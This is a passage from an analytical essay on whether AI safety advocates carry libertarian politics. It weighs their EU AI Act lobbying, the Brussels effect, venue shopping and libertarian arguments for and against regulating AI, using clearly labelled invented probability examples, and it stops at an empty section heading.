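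A defender of the libertarian-roots claim could point out that audits are market-friendly, and that Brakel and Uuk cited Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that already accepted the need for independent audits before launch. But companies can ignore the results of voluntary audits, and the certificate Brakel and Uuk wanted would not have allowed that.

The codes of conduct are harder to reconcile with the claim. The model cards would have included the results of bias studies, and a European body would have drawn up guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Google (2023) had wanted something similar a month earlier. European legislation is unlikely to come much closer to the extropians' taste than disclosure and company-set commitments with guidance from a public body, but the Future of Life Institute wanted "hard law" instead.

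The evidence on fines is weaker. FLI's 2023 complaint that companies would face no consequence for wrongdoing implies that it wanted penalties, but its recommendations that July did not ask for fines. The explicit request came in 2026, when the fines were already law, and asking an authority to use an existing penalty is a smaller step than asking a legislature to create one. The Act's ceiling of 3% of global turnover is also lower than the 6% in the Digital Services Act and the 4% in the EU's data protection law, as Lawfare notes, though for a company like Alphabet it would still exceed €9 billion.

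### How scholars describe the advocates

In *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 conference paper, Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three camps in the AI debate and conclude that the camp concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster, wants "centralised control". They examined one manifesto-like text from each camp using the same questions, such as what future it describes, whose values it puts first and how far it presents people as still able to change course. For the existential-risk camp, they used *The Problem*, a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which calls for an "off switch" and an international effort to halt or strictly regulate AI development. They found the libertarian outlook in another camp, the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and were represented by a manifesto by the investor Marc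 Andreessen.

One text can't represent a whole field, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot. MIRI is an extreme choice, since a group that wants a worldwide halt will favour central control more than one that drafts amendments in Brussels. But it is a good test of the libertarian-roots claim because Yudkowsky co-founded it after years on the extropian email list. If the extropians' politics survived anywhere in AI safety, they should have survived there. The study does not examine the lobbying over the AI Act, so its finding is independent of that lobbying.

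Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) holds a version of the claim but still puts the best-known advocates on the side of control. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* treats longtermism, the view that the far future should be a central moral concern, as a strand of cyberlibertarianism, whose followers see democratic governments as obstacles to innovation. The paper says that cyberlibertarians and longtermists "reject democratic regulation of markets and technologies", but also that Bostrom and Yudkowsky "support centralised approaches" to the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. It contrasts them with Ben Goertzel, an early transhumanist who helped coin the term "artificial general intelligence", favours decentralised, crypto-anarchist forms of government and opposes regulating the technology.

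Belsunces Gonçalves can hold both views because the complaint is about who would be in charge. The paper describes the safety camp's approach as centralised and led by companies, and Oldenburg and Papyshev similarly accuse Bostrom and others of preferring rule by experts to wider public debate. Both may be fair, but they are criticisms of technocrats. An extropian libertarian, who believed in spontaneous order, would object to central direction whether experts or voters were in charge.

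An opponent with different politics describes the advocates in much the same way. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* says that they have created "organized and well-funded movements to lobby for regulation" and that their members hold key posts in the American and British governments. This account is hostile and offers little evidence of what the advocates think of the state in general. Surveys of their politics would be better evidence than any outsider's account.

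### Three versions of the claim

Whether this support refutes the libertarian-roots claim depends on what the claim means. The claim has at least three versions, each with different implications for how AI safety advocates would view EU regulation.

The preference version claims that advocates, if they could design regulation from scratch, would choose liability, insurance or disclosure over licences. Someone can hold that preference and still back a binding law, just as an economist who would rather have a carbon tax may vote for fuel-efficiency standards when no tax is on offer. Support for the Act is therefore only weak evidence against this version. The rules that advocates draft themselves are better evidence, and when FLI drafted its own articles it asked for a notified body. That evidence is imperfect, because FLI was amending a proposal that the Commission had already modelled on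 product-safety law, so it weakens the preference version without refuting it.

The tendency version holds that, across many disputes, advocates choosing between a strict rule and a mild one will usually back the mild one or stay out of it. If it were right, we would have expected advocates in November 2023 to accept the codes of conduct, or at least say little against them, but FLI attacked them. The European evidence weakens this version most. This version also matters most for policy, because it is the only one that would help a legislator guess what advocates will support next.

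The origin version is only the claim that the field's people and ideas passed through the extropian circle, with no effect on its politics today. *Transhumanism and AI*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, takes a similar position. It argues that technophiles developed AI safety because they wanted to build highly intelligent machines without the dangers, and that nobody would call a civil engineer "anti-bridge" for making sure that bridges stay up. It grants that the account by Gebru and Torres of a shared ancestry is "not entirely unfounded". The origin version is compatible with advocates either supporting or opposing the Act, so it can't explain anyone's view of regulation. Proponents of the libertarian-roots claim sometimes offer evidence for the origin version, such as who knew whom in the 1990s, and then draw a conclusion that only the tendency version would support.

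### A worked example with invented numbers

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the different pieces of European evidence should count against the tendency version. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a reader initially thinks the libertarian-roots claim is as likely to be true as false. She also thinks there is a 40% chance that advocates would support the EU rules if the claim is true, and an 80% chance if it is false. Out of 200 equally likely histories, the claim is true in 100, and advocates support the rules in 40 of those. They also support the rules in 80 of the 100 histories where the claim is false. Once she learns that advocates did support the rules, 120 histories remain possible. The claim is true in 40 of them, so her confidence in it falls from 50% to 33%.

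Suppose instead she learns that advocates opposed the voluntary codes. She puts the chance of that at 10% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. That leaves 10 histories in which the claim is true and 60 in which it is false, so her confidence falls to 10 out of 70, or about 14%.

What matters is the ratio between the two chances. Support for the rules is twice as likely if the claim is false, and opposition to the codes is six times as likely. In terms of odds, the rule is:

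odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Learning of the support would lower a reader's confidence in the libertarian-roots claim from 80% (odds of four to one) to 67%, and learning of the opposition to the codes would lower it to 40%.

Opposition to the codes is a better test of the claim than support for the Act, because a person with libertarian leanings would have few reasons to oppose the codes. Such a person might support the Act because it lets companies write their own safety frameworks, or because a bad law may look better than the worse one that would follow a disaster. But the codes offered roughly what advocates want, according to the claim, and Google and three large governments were already arguing for something similar, so anyone who campaigned against the codes was choosing more state control when less was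 available.

Groups with no libertarian past did the same things. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded from EU AI Act* argued for covering general-purpose models. When the three governments published their plan, Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged them not to undermine the Act and called "innovation versus regulation" a "false dichotomy", as ANSA (2023) reported. These groups' conduct doesn't weaken the test, because it is evidence about the 80% and the 60%, which describe how people without the inherited preference behave, and not about the 40% and the 10%.

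The most debatable figure is the 10% probability that advocates would oppose voluntary codes if the libertarian-roots claim were true. If that probability should be 30%, their opposition is only twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The reader's confidence in the claim then ends up at 33%, the same as if she had considered only their support for the Act's rules. A defender of the claim therefore needs to explain why people with a libertarian inheritance would reject voluntary codes for AI in particular.

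She also shouldn't apply both corrections, which would lower her estimate from 50% to about 8%. A group that opposes replacing binding rules with codes almost always supports the binding rules, so once she knows about the opposition, learning of the support adds almost no evidence. She should stop at about 14%.

### One case in one region

Proponents can reasonably reply that a tendency allows exceptions, so one counterexample doesn't refute the claim. If advocates chose the milder policy in seven disputes out of ten, their support for the EU rules could be one of the three exceptions.

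The reply doesn't help anyone who holds that the extropians' heirs reject all binding regulation, because one clear counterexample refutes that claim. It does help those who claim only that the heirs tend to reject it, because it makes the European case weaker evidence. Suppose advocates back the stricter rule in 30% of disputes if this weaker claim is true and in 50% if it is false. Learning that they did so in Europe would then lower a reader's confidence in the claim only from 50% to about 38%. The earlier example gave 14% because it assumed that a choice as clear as the one over the codes would be a rare exception. The right figure depends on how unusual that choice was, and one dispute can't settle that.

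The European disputes were not independent, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence. Advocates took the stricter side over FLI's draft article in 2022, its recommendations in July 2023, the codes that autumn, the Code of Practice in 2025 and enforcement in 2026. At the same invented odds, five independent disputes would lower the reader's confidence in the claim to about 7%. But Uuk co-wrote FLI's 2023 recommendations, and when the chief executives asked for their pause two years later, Caroli and Uuk (2025) defended the rules in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. That consistency is much stronger evidence about Uuk than about the field. The separate proposals from RCG and The Future Society are somewhat more independent, though people in a small policy community read and borrow from each other's papers.

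It is also unclear whom the claim describes. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, observes that the community has no formal membership, draws people from many countries and professions, and is impossible to define precisely. A defender of the claim can therefore argue that it was always about rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that policy staff in Brussels are the wrong people to test it on.

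This view has some merit. A commenter on a rationalist forum complained that a choice to build a "libertarian-leaning techie community" had backfired, because its members went on to help build and fund AI. If the people who kept the extropians' politics mostly went into companies, the libertarian-roots claim could be true of the social scene but false of the advocates who came out of it. Some effective altruists are still suspicious of the state. One objected on the movement's forum that proposals to control the world's supply of computing power would look draconian in any other context and might lead to permanent authoritarian rule. But he was answering the people who had made those proposals, who wanted to slow AI down to prevent a catastrophe.

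## The view that advocates adapt to where laws are being made

Even someone who would rather leave AI to courts and insurers might have gone to Brussels, because legislators there were writing a law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. FLI, which became one of the most active safety groups in Brussels, began its work there in May and hired its two EU staff that year. On this view, a European regulation was coming even if advocates preferred another instrument, so they could either try to shape it or stay out.

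If advocates adapt to where laws are being made, their support for the rules is weak evidence of what they would choose if they could pick any policy. In the invented numbers used earlier, a reader put the chance that advocates would support the rules at 40% if the libertarian-roots claim was true and 80% if it was false. But advocates with libertarian leanings who adapt in this way would be nearly as likely to support the rules as anyone else, so the 40% should be close to 80%, and learning of their support would hardly change the reader's view of the claim. Their support isn't evidence for the claim either, since technocrats, social democrats and people with no politics could have made the same tactical choice.

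### The law came first

Two years before the Act was proposed, few people who worried about advanced AI thought Europe mattered much. Torges (2019), in *How Europe might matter for AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that the best reason to work on European policy was a personal one. Many American government jobs are open only to citizens, so a German who wanted to work on AI policy might do better at home. He found the more general reasons "fairly weak". One reader replied that Europe's "gusto for regulation" was a good reason to be interested, but agreed when pressed that it didn't make Europe more important than the United States or China.

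Interest in the EU grew after the proposal. Aird's *Collection of work on 'Should you focus on the EU'* lists fourteen pieces on whether people worried about catastrophic risk should concentrate on the EU. Three date from 2019 and 2020, one from 2021, and ten from 2022 or the first days of 2023. Aird calls the list quick and low-effort, so it may have missed some pieces, especially older ones. Interest in AI policy was also growing generally, so the proposal doesn't explain all of the increase.

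The Future of Life Institute (FLI) records on its page *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* that, before the draft appeared, it commented on the Commission's white paper and published an open letter from leading European AI researchers. This fits the tactical view fairly well, because the Commission used the white paper to announce that it was considering a law.

### How a European law reaches American companies

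Brussels was attractive because a European law might govern companies everywhere. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, named the mechanism. Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued that the EU can set rules for world markets without a treaty or any other government's cooperation. When she explained the theory in an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions, all of which must hold:

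1. **A large market.** Foreign companies can't afford to stop selling there.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** The jurisdiction has institutions able to write and enforce detailed rules.
3. **Political will.** It chooses to make its rules strict. The United States has the market and the capacity, but since about 1990 it has mostly lacked the will.
4. **Inelastic targets.** The people or things that the rules depend on can't easily leave. Capital can move to another country when financial rules tighten, but consumers stay where they live.
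5. **Non-divisibility.** Companies find it better to follow one standard worldwide than to make different versions for different markets.

The last condition determines whether a European rule has any effect outside Europe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns €200 million a year in Europe and would spend €30 million complying with a new rule, so it stays in the European market. Keeping a separate, non-compliant version for the rest of the world would cost another €20 million a year, while selling the European version there would reduce sales by only €5 million. The company therefore sells the European version everywhere, including in Brazil, whose parliament never voted on the rule.

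Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. Companies may also keep a single standard because the product is technically hard to split, because production is cheaper at scale, or because customers elsewhere would resent getting less protection than Europeans. Microsoft, for example, extended the protections of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to its users worldwide. In the separate de jure effect, other governments copy the European rule. Companies that already comply may lobby for this, since it puts their local competitors under the same burden.

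The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, applied this theory to the draft Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022). Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the Act. They expected the de facto effect to be strongest for high-risk products sold by large American technology companies, a category they put at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Higher compliance costs give companies more reason to leave the EU market or make a separate version for it. The Commission estimated that compliance would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, though a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%.

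The Commission's draft had no special duties for foundation models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act might have a Brussels effect on these models anyway, because developers would want products built on them to meet EU requirements by default. They noted that legislators might add duties for the models themselves, as FLI was then asking. They thought it much less likely that the US federal government would copy the Act, and considered California more likely to do so. Advocates who expected no law from Congress could therefore still hope that EU rules would affect American companies through their European sales.

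The argument works better for some duties than for others. A company is unlikely to train separate large models for Europe and the rest of the world, so if it has to test a model for dangerous capabilities or secure it against theft, people everywhere get some of the benefit. But it can easily make a chatbot refuse certain requests only from European users. It can also release a model in America first and in Europe later, once it has finished the extra work. Safety advocates cared most about testing and security, the duties more likely to have benefits outside Europe, which helps explain their interest in EU law.

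The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* notes that the UK and the US have deliberately taken a different approach to AI, but judges that the main causes of the effect are largely intact, including Europe's position as the largest importer of digital services. Libertarians object to the effect itself. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, sides with critics who call it coercion because people outside Europe end up under rules they had no part in making. Bradford thinks the EU doesn't need to coerce anyone, because market forces are enough. Few global companies can do without the EU market, and those that adapt to its rules often choose to follow them elsewhere. The advocates counted this worldwide reach in the Act's favour, though people who distrust regulators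 would normally see it as a drawback.

### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

In *What is the EU AI Act and why should you care* (2021), the post that introduced many effective altruists to the Act, a user called MathiasKB wrote that the community was hesitant to engage with policy "for good reason", since "we barely know what good AI policy looks like". But he argued that governments would legislate whether or not the community felt ready, so the choice was to engage "now or never". EU laws also tend to last for decades without major changes. One reader thought the Act was probably good overall but warned that early institutions can become rigid and may fix features in place before anyone understands the problem well.

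A few months later, in *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* (2022), MathiasKB asked whether each of Bradford's five conditions would hold in two simplified futures. In a slow take-off, private companies improve AI step by step and fund themselves through sales. In a fast take-off, governments and a few companies race for a sudden breakthrough that gives the winner nearly everything.

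| Bradford's condition | Slow take-off | Fast take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Political will | Holds | Holds |
| Large market | Holds, because companies need European customers | Fails, because winning the race is worth more than European sales |
| Regulatory capacity | Holds | Fails, because member states block rules that conflict with their national interests |
| Inelastic targets | Holds | Fails, because developers that the rules slow down move away or lose |
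| Non-divisibility | Holds | Holds |

His fourth row is less convincing than the rest. In Bradford's theory, consumers are the immobile target, so a developer that moves its laboratory out of Europe must still comply if it sells there. It can avoid the law only by giving up European customers, which the second row already covers. His conclusion still holds, because the law cannot reach a company willing to give up those customers. A laboratory racing in secret might never come under these rules, since the Act exempts research-only models.

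Support for the EU rules therefore depends partly on a forecast of how AI will improve. Someone who expects gradual improvement has much more reason to work in Brussels than someone who expects a sudden leap. Neither forecast requires a view about markets and the state, so a safety researcher who ignored Brussels wasn't necessarily a libertarian.

The fullest list of arguments came at the end of January 2022, in *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance*. Besides the Brussels effect, its author listed these arguments in favour:

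- The EU was making its decisions at that moment, and the legal meaning of terms such as "robustness" could shape industry practice for 15 to 30 years.
- Europe might be the easiest place to promote safety, because its consumers demand trustworthy products, its treaties contain the precautionary principle (that a lack of full proof is no reason to ignore a serious risk), and it has a commercial interest in slowing down the leaders.
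- People who took part would gain contacts and credibility that they could use later.
- Only about five people in the movement worked full-time on EU AI policy, so one more could make a large difference.

On the other side, only 10 of 74 known projects to build artificial general intelligence were in the EU, and the EU has almost no say over military research. Its rules might slow American developers more than Chinese ones, because the Americans earn more of their income in Europe. Talking to politicians about very powerful AI might persuade them to race for it, or make safety a partisan subject. Nobody could show that any recommendation from the movement would improve on what the EU would do anyway. The author considered the EU relevant on balance, but said they disagreed with three of the listed arguments.

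None of the opposing arguments is that governments should leave AI to the market, although the author was trying to strengthen the opposing case and asked readers to add anything missing. Members of the forum speak fairly freely to one another, so a preference for markets should have appeared there if it were common among them. The sample is biased, though, since people who think regulation is a mistake have little reason to read about careers in Brussels.

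### What advocates said their reasons were

Advocates may support the rules because a law is under way and outsiders can influence it, or because they think binding rules are a good way to make AI safe. The view that advocates adapt to where laws are being made holds only if the first kind of reason dominates.

On the same day as that list, FLI's two Brussels staff, Brakel and Uuk, invited questions on the forum. In *AMA* ("ask me anything"), they explained that FLI was concentrating on the Act because it was the first AI law from a major regulator and could set regulators around the world "on a certain path" that would affect how they dealt with increasingly powerful systems. Both reasons concern the opportunity to shape regulation, as does a more personal one in the same thread. It was that a European is better placed to work on EU policy than on American or Chinese policy, and that the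 field was neglected enough to matter even if other regions mattered more.

FLI's other European priority was a treaty on autonomous weapons. Brakel explained that the staff focused mainly on national governments for this, because the EU has little influence over security.

Effective altruists gave similar reasons for several years. *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy*, a career guide from February 2024, suggests that people might work in Brussels to make other governments more likely to copy EU rules. *Europe's current role in the global governance of AI* also expresses hope that Europe can be a pioneer through the Brussels effect, but only if it builds its own AI capacity. That is an odd thing for someone worried about an AI race to want, unless they value Europe's influence very highly.

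Advocates also gave reasons to do with the law itself. In his 2021 post, MathiasKB reported that effective altruists liked the continuous monitoring of high-risk systems and the requirement for what he called a working off-switch, and that they wanted the draft to cover general-purpose AI. *European Union AI Development and Governance Partnerships* (2022) says that many effective altruist organisations considered the EU's approach "broadly correct", so spreading it abroad might be worthwhile. In November 2023, FLI attacked voluntary codes, arguing that codes without penalties don't work.

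The Brussels effect can't explain by itself why advocates pushed for stricter rules. If European law spreads across the world, people who think regulation does harm have even more reason to go to Brussels to weaken it. The forum posts *Should you work in the European Union* and *Partnerships* both say that it would be important to stop the EU's approach from spreading if it turned out badly. Google also had a lot at stake in Brussels, and it lobbied for lighter duties. The chance to influence rules worldwide explains why advocates went to Brussels, but the tactical view can explain why they wanted stricter rules only by assuming that they thought binding rules would do more good than harm.

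A defender of the tactical view can reply that the law was going to pass anyway, so even someone reluctant to regulate might prefer a law that covered the most dangerous models to one that burdened hiring software and left those models out. That would explain FLI's draft articles of 2022. It does less to explain why FLI objected in November 2023, when three large governments proposed using codes of conduct for those models instead.

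### How interest groups choose where to lobby

Political scientists call this behaviour venue shopping and have studied it for decades, mostly among trade associations, unions and campaign groups. A group that can choose between a national ministry, a parliament, a court and the European Commission tends to look for the one most likely to help. Groups with little influence over their own government, for instance, may lobby EU institutions instead.

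Advocates differ a good deal in how much they adapt to where laws are being made. In *Domestic Embeddedness and the Dynamics of Multilevel Venue Shopping*, Beyers and Kerremans (2012) found that interest organisations in France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany varied substantially in how far they sought access to the EU's several levels of government. They connected this variation to how deeply the organisations were rooted in domestic politics. *Interest Groups as Multi-Venue Players*, a study of lobbying in California and Switzerland, found that citizen groups were active in several venues more often than business groups, whatever the policy area or political system. FLI, a non-profit that lobbied the EU institutions on one subject and national governments on another, fits that finding.

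Groups also adapt their arguments. In *Framing in context*, a study of lobbying at the European Commission, Mahoney, Klüver and Opper (2015) note that groups seek an advantage by stressing some aspects of a proposal and ignoring others, and argue that the choice depends on both the group and its surroundings. FLI is a clear example. In January 2022 Brakel and Uuk told forum readers that one of their two European priorities was to reduce the "(existential) risk" from increasingly powerful AI. FLI's paper for legislators that May left that risk out. In the same forum thread, Brakel and Uuk said that FLI had backed a statement by EDRi on bias and discrimination, and that many people in Brussels were unaware of long-term risks but receptive.

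A group can change its argument without changing its request. FLI told both audiences that it wanted the Act strengthened, and its call to cover general-purpose systems matched what effective altruists had been suggesting among themselves. These studies make it likely that safety groups would choose their venue and wording tactically. They are much weaker evidence that the groups asked Brussels for something other than what they really wanted, which the tactical view also requires.

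### What the tactical view predicts

If advocates adapt to each legislature, they will probably ask for strict rules where these have a chance of passing and for disclosure or liability rules where they don't. They will probably also scale back a request once legislators have refused it, and say little about the laws they would most like, because a lobbyist who says she would prefer a different law weakens her case for the one being considered.

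The record in Brussels partly matches the first prediction. After the final Act omitted the certification FLI wanted, the 2025 coalition asked only for compulsory outside testing, and by 2026 the advocates' letters were mostly about enforcement. But in 2023 FLI had asked for more than the negotiators would give, which could have been either a tactical opening bid or a sincere attempt to get certification.

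The second prediction is harder to check, because advocates may keep quiet about their preferences for several reasons. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the Act's transparency and adversarial-testing requirements to safety advocates working inside regulatory bodies, and officials don't usually publish the law they would have preferred. When a forum reader asked FLI's staff, among other things, which EU institution had been most receptive to their preferred policies, they answered one part of his message in public and the rest privately, which may only have been courtesy. Many advocates may also have had no first choice to hide, such as liability over licences, if MathiasKB was right that they barely knew what good policy looked like.

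The tactical view risks explaining any behaviour. Its defenders can call a strict request an opening bid, a mild one realism, and silence discretion, so nothing advocates did in Brussels could count against the view. To avoid this, defenders would have to make their predictions before looking at the requests. For each legislature, they could use only the legislators' own drafts and statements to estimate the strictest rule with a realistic chance of passing, then say how far beyond it a request could go and still count as bargaining. They would also have to say what the view predicts a group will do after a refusal. A group that is bargaining drops the request or trades it for something else, whereas a group that wants the rule for its own sake keeps asking even when it has nothing left to gain.

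Lobbying in Brussels alone is poor evidence of whether advocates sincerely support binding rules or request them as a tactic. Because the Commission began with a proposal for binding rules, both kinds of advocate would have asked for more of them. The two should differ where legislators are hostile to regulation, so comparing what the same groups request in other countries is better evidence.

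## The view that libertarians make an exception for catastrophic risk

Some people in AI safety call themselves libertarians and still want governments to restrict AI. They argue that a technology that might kill everyone is a special case, where their usual reasons for distrusting regulation either don't apply or support having rules. They don't present this as a compromise with whatever law is being drafted.

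If many advocates think this way, the best European evidence against the libertarian-roots claim becomes much weaker. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a reader gave libertarian-leaning advocates a 10% chance of opposing the voluntary codes of November 2023, and other advocates 60%. But libertarians who make an exception for catastrophe have a reason to oppose voluntary codes, which wouldn't stop a company determined to go ahead. If their chance of opposing the codes is really 50%, learning of the opposition lowers the reader's confidence in the claim only from 50% to about 45%.

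### Delay as a benefit

One libertarian set out the argument on LessWrong for readers puzzled that libertarians like the writer were asking for regulation. The writer says deontological libertarians oppose state intervention because it violates people's sovereignty, whatever else it achieves. Consequentialist libertarians oppose it because they observe that the harmful side effects of rules tend to outweigh the intended good.

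The post is mainly addressed to the second group. Regulation makes it more expensive to run a business or do research, so it slows technological progress and economic growth. Libertarians normally object to this because they think progress and growth are good. But someone who expects a particular technology to kill everyone within a decade or so should want it to arrive later, and regulation often delays technology even when lawmakers have other aims.

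This case for regulation does not require much faith in government. The writer hopes only that regulation will give researchers time to solve the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe, and doesn't expect officials to settle ethical questions or government-mandated tests to catch a dangerous system before its release. The writer puts Yudkowsky in a category of his own because Yudkowsky specifically wants a worldwide moratorium on training runs above a certain size, during which scientists would try to increase human intelligence so that people could solve the safety problem.

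The writer says that most of the policy and communications staff they know are not libertarians, and that the libertarians among the advocates tend to be more pessimistic. A reader suggested that this could be a selection effect known as Berkson's bias. Suppose people ask for regulation only when their fear of AI and their comfort with the state together exceed some threshold. Libertarians have little comfort with the state, so they need a lot of fear to reach it. Libertarians who support regulation will then be more pessimistic than other supporters, even if libertarians in general are no more pessimistic than anyone else. The exception view therefore makes the testable prediction that libertarians who think the risk is small should oppose the rules.

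Delay also helps only if researchers make good use of it. Another reader said the important thing is the amount and quality of research, and would rather have 30 years with ten million researchers than 3,000 years with ten. Stopping chip production for a year in 2003 would have postponed AI by about a year and done almost nothing for safety. The same reader thought a ban on starting large training runs was the worst kind of delay. Algorithms would keep improving during the ban while safety researchers had no stronger models to study, and companies would start enormous runs the day it ended. This reader thought it more promising to require safety evaluations before a company could release a model.

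A footnote to the post shows how a libertarian who is very afraid of AI could still reject regulation. In its example, AI arrives in ten years without intervention, with a 90% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of a good future led by technology executives. With intervention, AI arrives in 20 years, and the chance that someone aligns it, or makes it pursue the goals they intend, rises to 20%. But three-quarters of those cases end in an authoritarian dystopia. Regulation therefore halves the chance of a good future, to 5%, even though it makes alignment more likely.

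### Apocalypse insurance

Deontological libertarians may find none of this persuasive, because they object to coercion even when it works. Nate Soares of MIRI, writing under his forum name, offers them an argument in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (So8res, 2023). He starts from the saying that your right to swing your fists ends where my nose begins, by which libertarians can object to being hit without making an exception to their principles.

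He then considers a neighbour whose factory fills the air with lead dust and endangers your child. You could hire mercenaries to close it, but the neighbour could hire more. A common libertarian answer is to make the neighbour pay for the damage, which economists call "internalising the externality". If the bill is large enough, the neighbour will find another metal or contain the dust.

Charging people for the damage they cause fails when they can't afford to pay for it, which is why insurance exists. Soares gives the example of a hundred people who each have a 1% risk of causing damage ten times greater than they can afford. On average one of them will cause it, so the group can cover the loss if each person contributes a tenth of what they could pay. Soares thinks people shouldn't be free to impose risks that neither their own money nor their insurance would cover. They would keep the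 profits if things went well and leave others with the losses if they didn't, which he regards as a form of theft.

Ordinary insurance can't cover the end of the world, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim and so would sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares therefore wants AI companies to pay in advance, directly to everyone whose life they put at risk. He compares them to airlines, whose planes impose a tiny risk on the people they fly over. A strict libertarian might charge airlines a tiny sum for that risk, which would give them a reason to build safer planes.

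As an invented example, suppose a company's next model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, and each person would accept compensation for that risk at a rate of $1 million for certain death. The company would owe each person $1,000, or $8 trillion in total. No company could pay that out of its own funds, so it would have to make the model much safer or stop. A market-friendly instrument that charges in proportion to risk can therefore amount to a ban.

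Soares leaves several questions open. The most serious is who would estimate the risk, because whoever does so decides whether the industry can exist, and libertarians would be wary of giving anyone that power. He does suggest large real-money prediction markets as one way for society to notice the risk. A company might pay partly with a share of the wealth its AI would create, but it can't fairly claim all of that wealth if a safer rival would have created it a little later. People who will never be born if humanity dies out may also deserve compensation.

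Ideally, he would enforce the payments without a state, by having everyone else refuse to trade with companies that didn't pay, but he doubts that the world can organise this. He spent years on technical research, partly because he didn't expect government intervention to work, and the research didn't succeed. Although he calls states a last resort, he now advocates a worldwide shutdown of AI development enforced by states, because "governments are the tools we have" and because alliances between states have worked before, in the case of nuclear weapons.

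### The reply that regulation makes the danger worse

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog *Maximum Progress*, doesn't deny that AI companies may be putting the world at risk. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that this isn't enough to justify government control, because governments have worse incentives. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe falls outside any one country and after the next election, so politicians will neglect it, as he thinks they have neglected public debt and climate change. He says they are rewarded instead for military strength and for favours to small, well-organised groups. Governments strictly regulated nuclear technology, yet they raced each other to build the weapons while the civilian industry stagnated. He expects governments to restrain private AI and keep building it for their armies.

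Tabarrok also answers the reply that advocates are trying to change those incentives. The American environmental movement of the 1970s did this better than almost anyone, he argues, and won the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). He counts NEPA among the most powerful regulations ever passed, but it now has exemptions for oil and gas projects and not for solar and wind farms, so it holds back the move away from fossil fuels. He warns that many AI safety proposals require permits for models just as NEPA requires them for construction. FLI's 2023 request for a certificate before release is one such proposal.

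One reader asked why someone who worries about politicians' short terms would trust companies that look only to the next quarter. Tabarrok answered that asset prices make owners care about the future. A farmer about to retire, for example, won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. But this incentive depends on someone being there to buy the farm, and extinction would leave no buyers. An owner who would lose everything in a far smaller disaster also has no further financial reason to prevent a larger one. Tabarrok granted that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways.

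Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, complained that Tabarrok hadn't engaged with the people he was criticising. Kokotajlo wrote that advocates such as Yudkowsky know regulation often misfires or gets captured by the industry it covers, but they think leaving advanced AI unregulated is even more likely to end badly. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusts that form of argument. Quoting Scott Garrabrant, he wrote that if the pessimists are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do. Their efforts matter most if they are wrong, and in that case they shouldn't be taking large, risky actions. Ngo thinks the regulation that the most pessimistic people want could lead to totalitarianism, or leave alignment to governments that are worse at it than companies. Kokotajlo answered that by the same reasoning surgeons shouldn't operate on a patient who will probably die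 without treatment.

The disagreement depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is. In a later exchange, Matthew Barnett, who put the chance at not much above 10%, pointed out that about 0.7% of the world's people die each year, many of whom advanced AI might have saved. For someone who cares mainly about people alive now, a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.7 percentage points. Barnett thought a pause might do that but doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would help. Kokotajlo thought a year's pause just as human-level AI arrived would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points.

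A former libertarian on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Tabarrok had shown only that governments will regulate AI badly by default, not that campaigning for particular rules does harm. Tabarrok replied that the environmentalists had also campaigned for particular rules and got them.

An essay in the same circles, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, illustrates the danger with four short stories, three of them involving an imaginary American agency or licensing law:

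- A safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to spend her time on its poor recognition of faces with tattoos or piercings, because that is what the agency checks.
- The agency refuses computing power for a harmless safety experiment and approves huge requests from defence contractors, whose paperwork it knows how to read.
- A frightened United States shuts its AI companies down. Researchers move abroad, and within four years the same technology exists in countries that care less about safety.
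- A law forbids large models without a licence. Open-source models disappear, and three AI companies end up with most of the economy.

The EU rules are more vulnerable to the first of these problems than to the others. An early draft of the Code would have had safety teams assess large-scale discrimination alongside biological weapons. The last problem applies less, because the Act requires no licence and has lighter rules for most open-source models. The Act would also still cover a company that moved its researchers abroad, as in the third problem, if it kept selling in Europe.

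Other members of these communities thought the case against regulation got too little attention. In *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, an effective altruist shared, without endorsing, an essay by the free-market economist because its arguments rarely came up in conversation or in AI governance courses. The post suggests that by then most effective altruists interested in AI policy supported regulation.

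### A narrower exception for misuse

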